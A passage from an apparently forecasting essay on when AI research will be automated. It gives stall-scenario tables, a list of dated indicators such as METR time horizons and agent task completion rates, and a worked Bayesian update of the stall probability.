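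| Chance of a stall | Length | Median | Not automated by end of 2031 | Not automated by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Spring 2029 | 23% | 9% |
| 10% | 4 years | July 2029 | 29% | 10% |
| 30% | 4 years | April 2030 | 40% | 13% |
| 30% | 10 years | April 2030 | 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 4 years | June 2032 | 57% | 17% |

A 30% chance of a stall delays the median arrival of automated AI research by only about a year. The stall's length doesn't change the median, because the cases without a stall bring the cumulative probability to 50% before even the shorter stall ends. But a ten-year stall more than doubles the chance that automated AI research still hasn't arrived by the end of 2035. For anyone planning for a late arrival, how long a stall might last therefore matters more than the median.

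The earlier estimate of three major ideas in ten years gives a rough length for the stall. If a stall ends when the next such idea arrives, the average wait is about 3.3 years, and the chance of waiting more than ten is about 5% (*e*<sup>−3</sup>). The wait could be longer, because the idea also has to remove the limit causing the stall. Treating a stall as a freeze is also a simplification, since progress could continue slowly.

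### Signs to watch for

Some of the figures in this debate will be updated during 2027, so readers can decide now which results would surprise them. If METR's 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, it will be about 226 hours in June 2027, or about 98 hours if it doubles every seven months. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that he expected AI to speed up progress further over the next twelve months, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*.

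| By | Move the estimate earlier if | Move it later if |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Claude does most of the work in over half of Anthropic's research tasks | The share is still below 35% |
| May 2027 | OpenAI's agents complete over 65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks | They complete under 45% |
| June 2027 | METR's 50% horizon is above 225 hours | It is below 100 hours |
| June 2027 | METR's staff find some AI-designed tests useful | They still find none |
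| October 2027 | Google's capability index rises faster than before | It stays on its old line |
| End of 2027 | Experts accept agents' papers in new shadow evaluations, and agents supply central ideas for leading models | Experts still reject the papers, and people supply nearly all the ideas |
| March 2028 | OpenAI shows a system that chooses and completes its own research | OpenAI postpones its target or weakens the definition |
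| End of 2028 | AI has built a leading model's successor without people | Every leading model still depends on human researchers |

How far to move depends on how often a sign would appear in each case. Suppose you start with a 30% chance of a stall at the end of 2027. If a stall is coming, you think there is an 80% chance that METR's horizon will be below 100 hours in June, because progress would already be slowing. If no stall is coming, you put that chance at 20%. A horizon below 100 hours should then raise your estimate of a stall to

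$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%$$

while a longer horizon should lower it to about 10%. In the illustrative table, that one measurement would move the median to around the middle of 2032 or back to July 2029.
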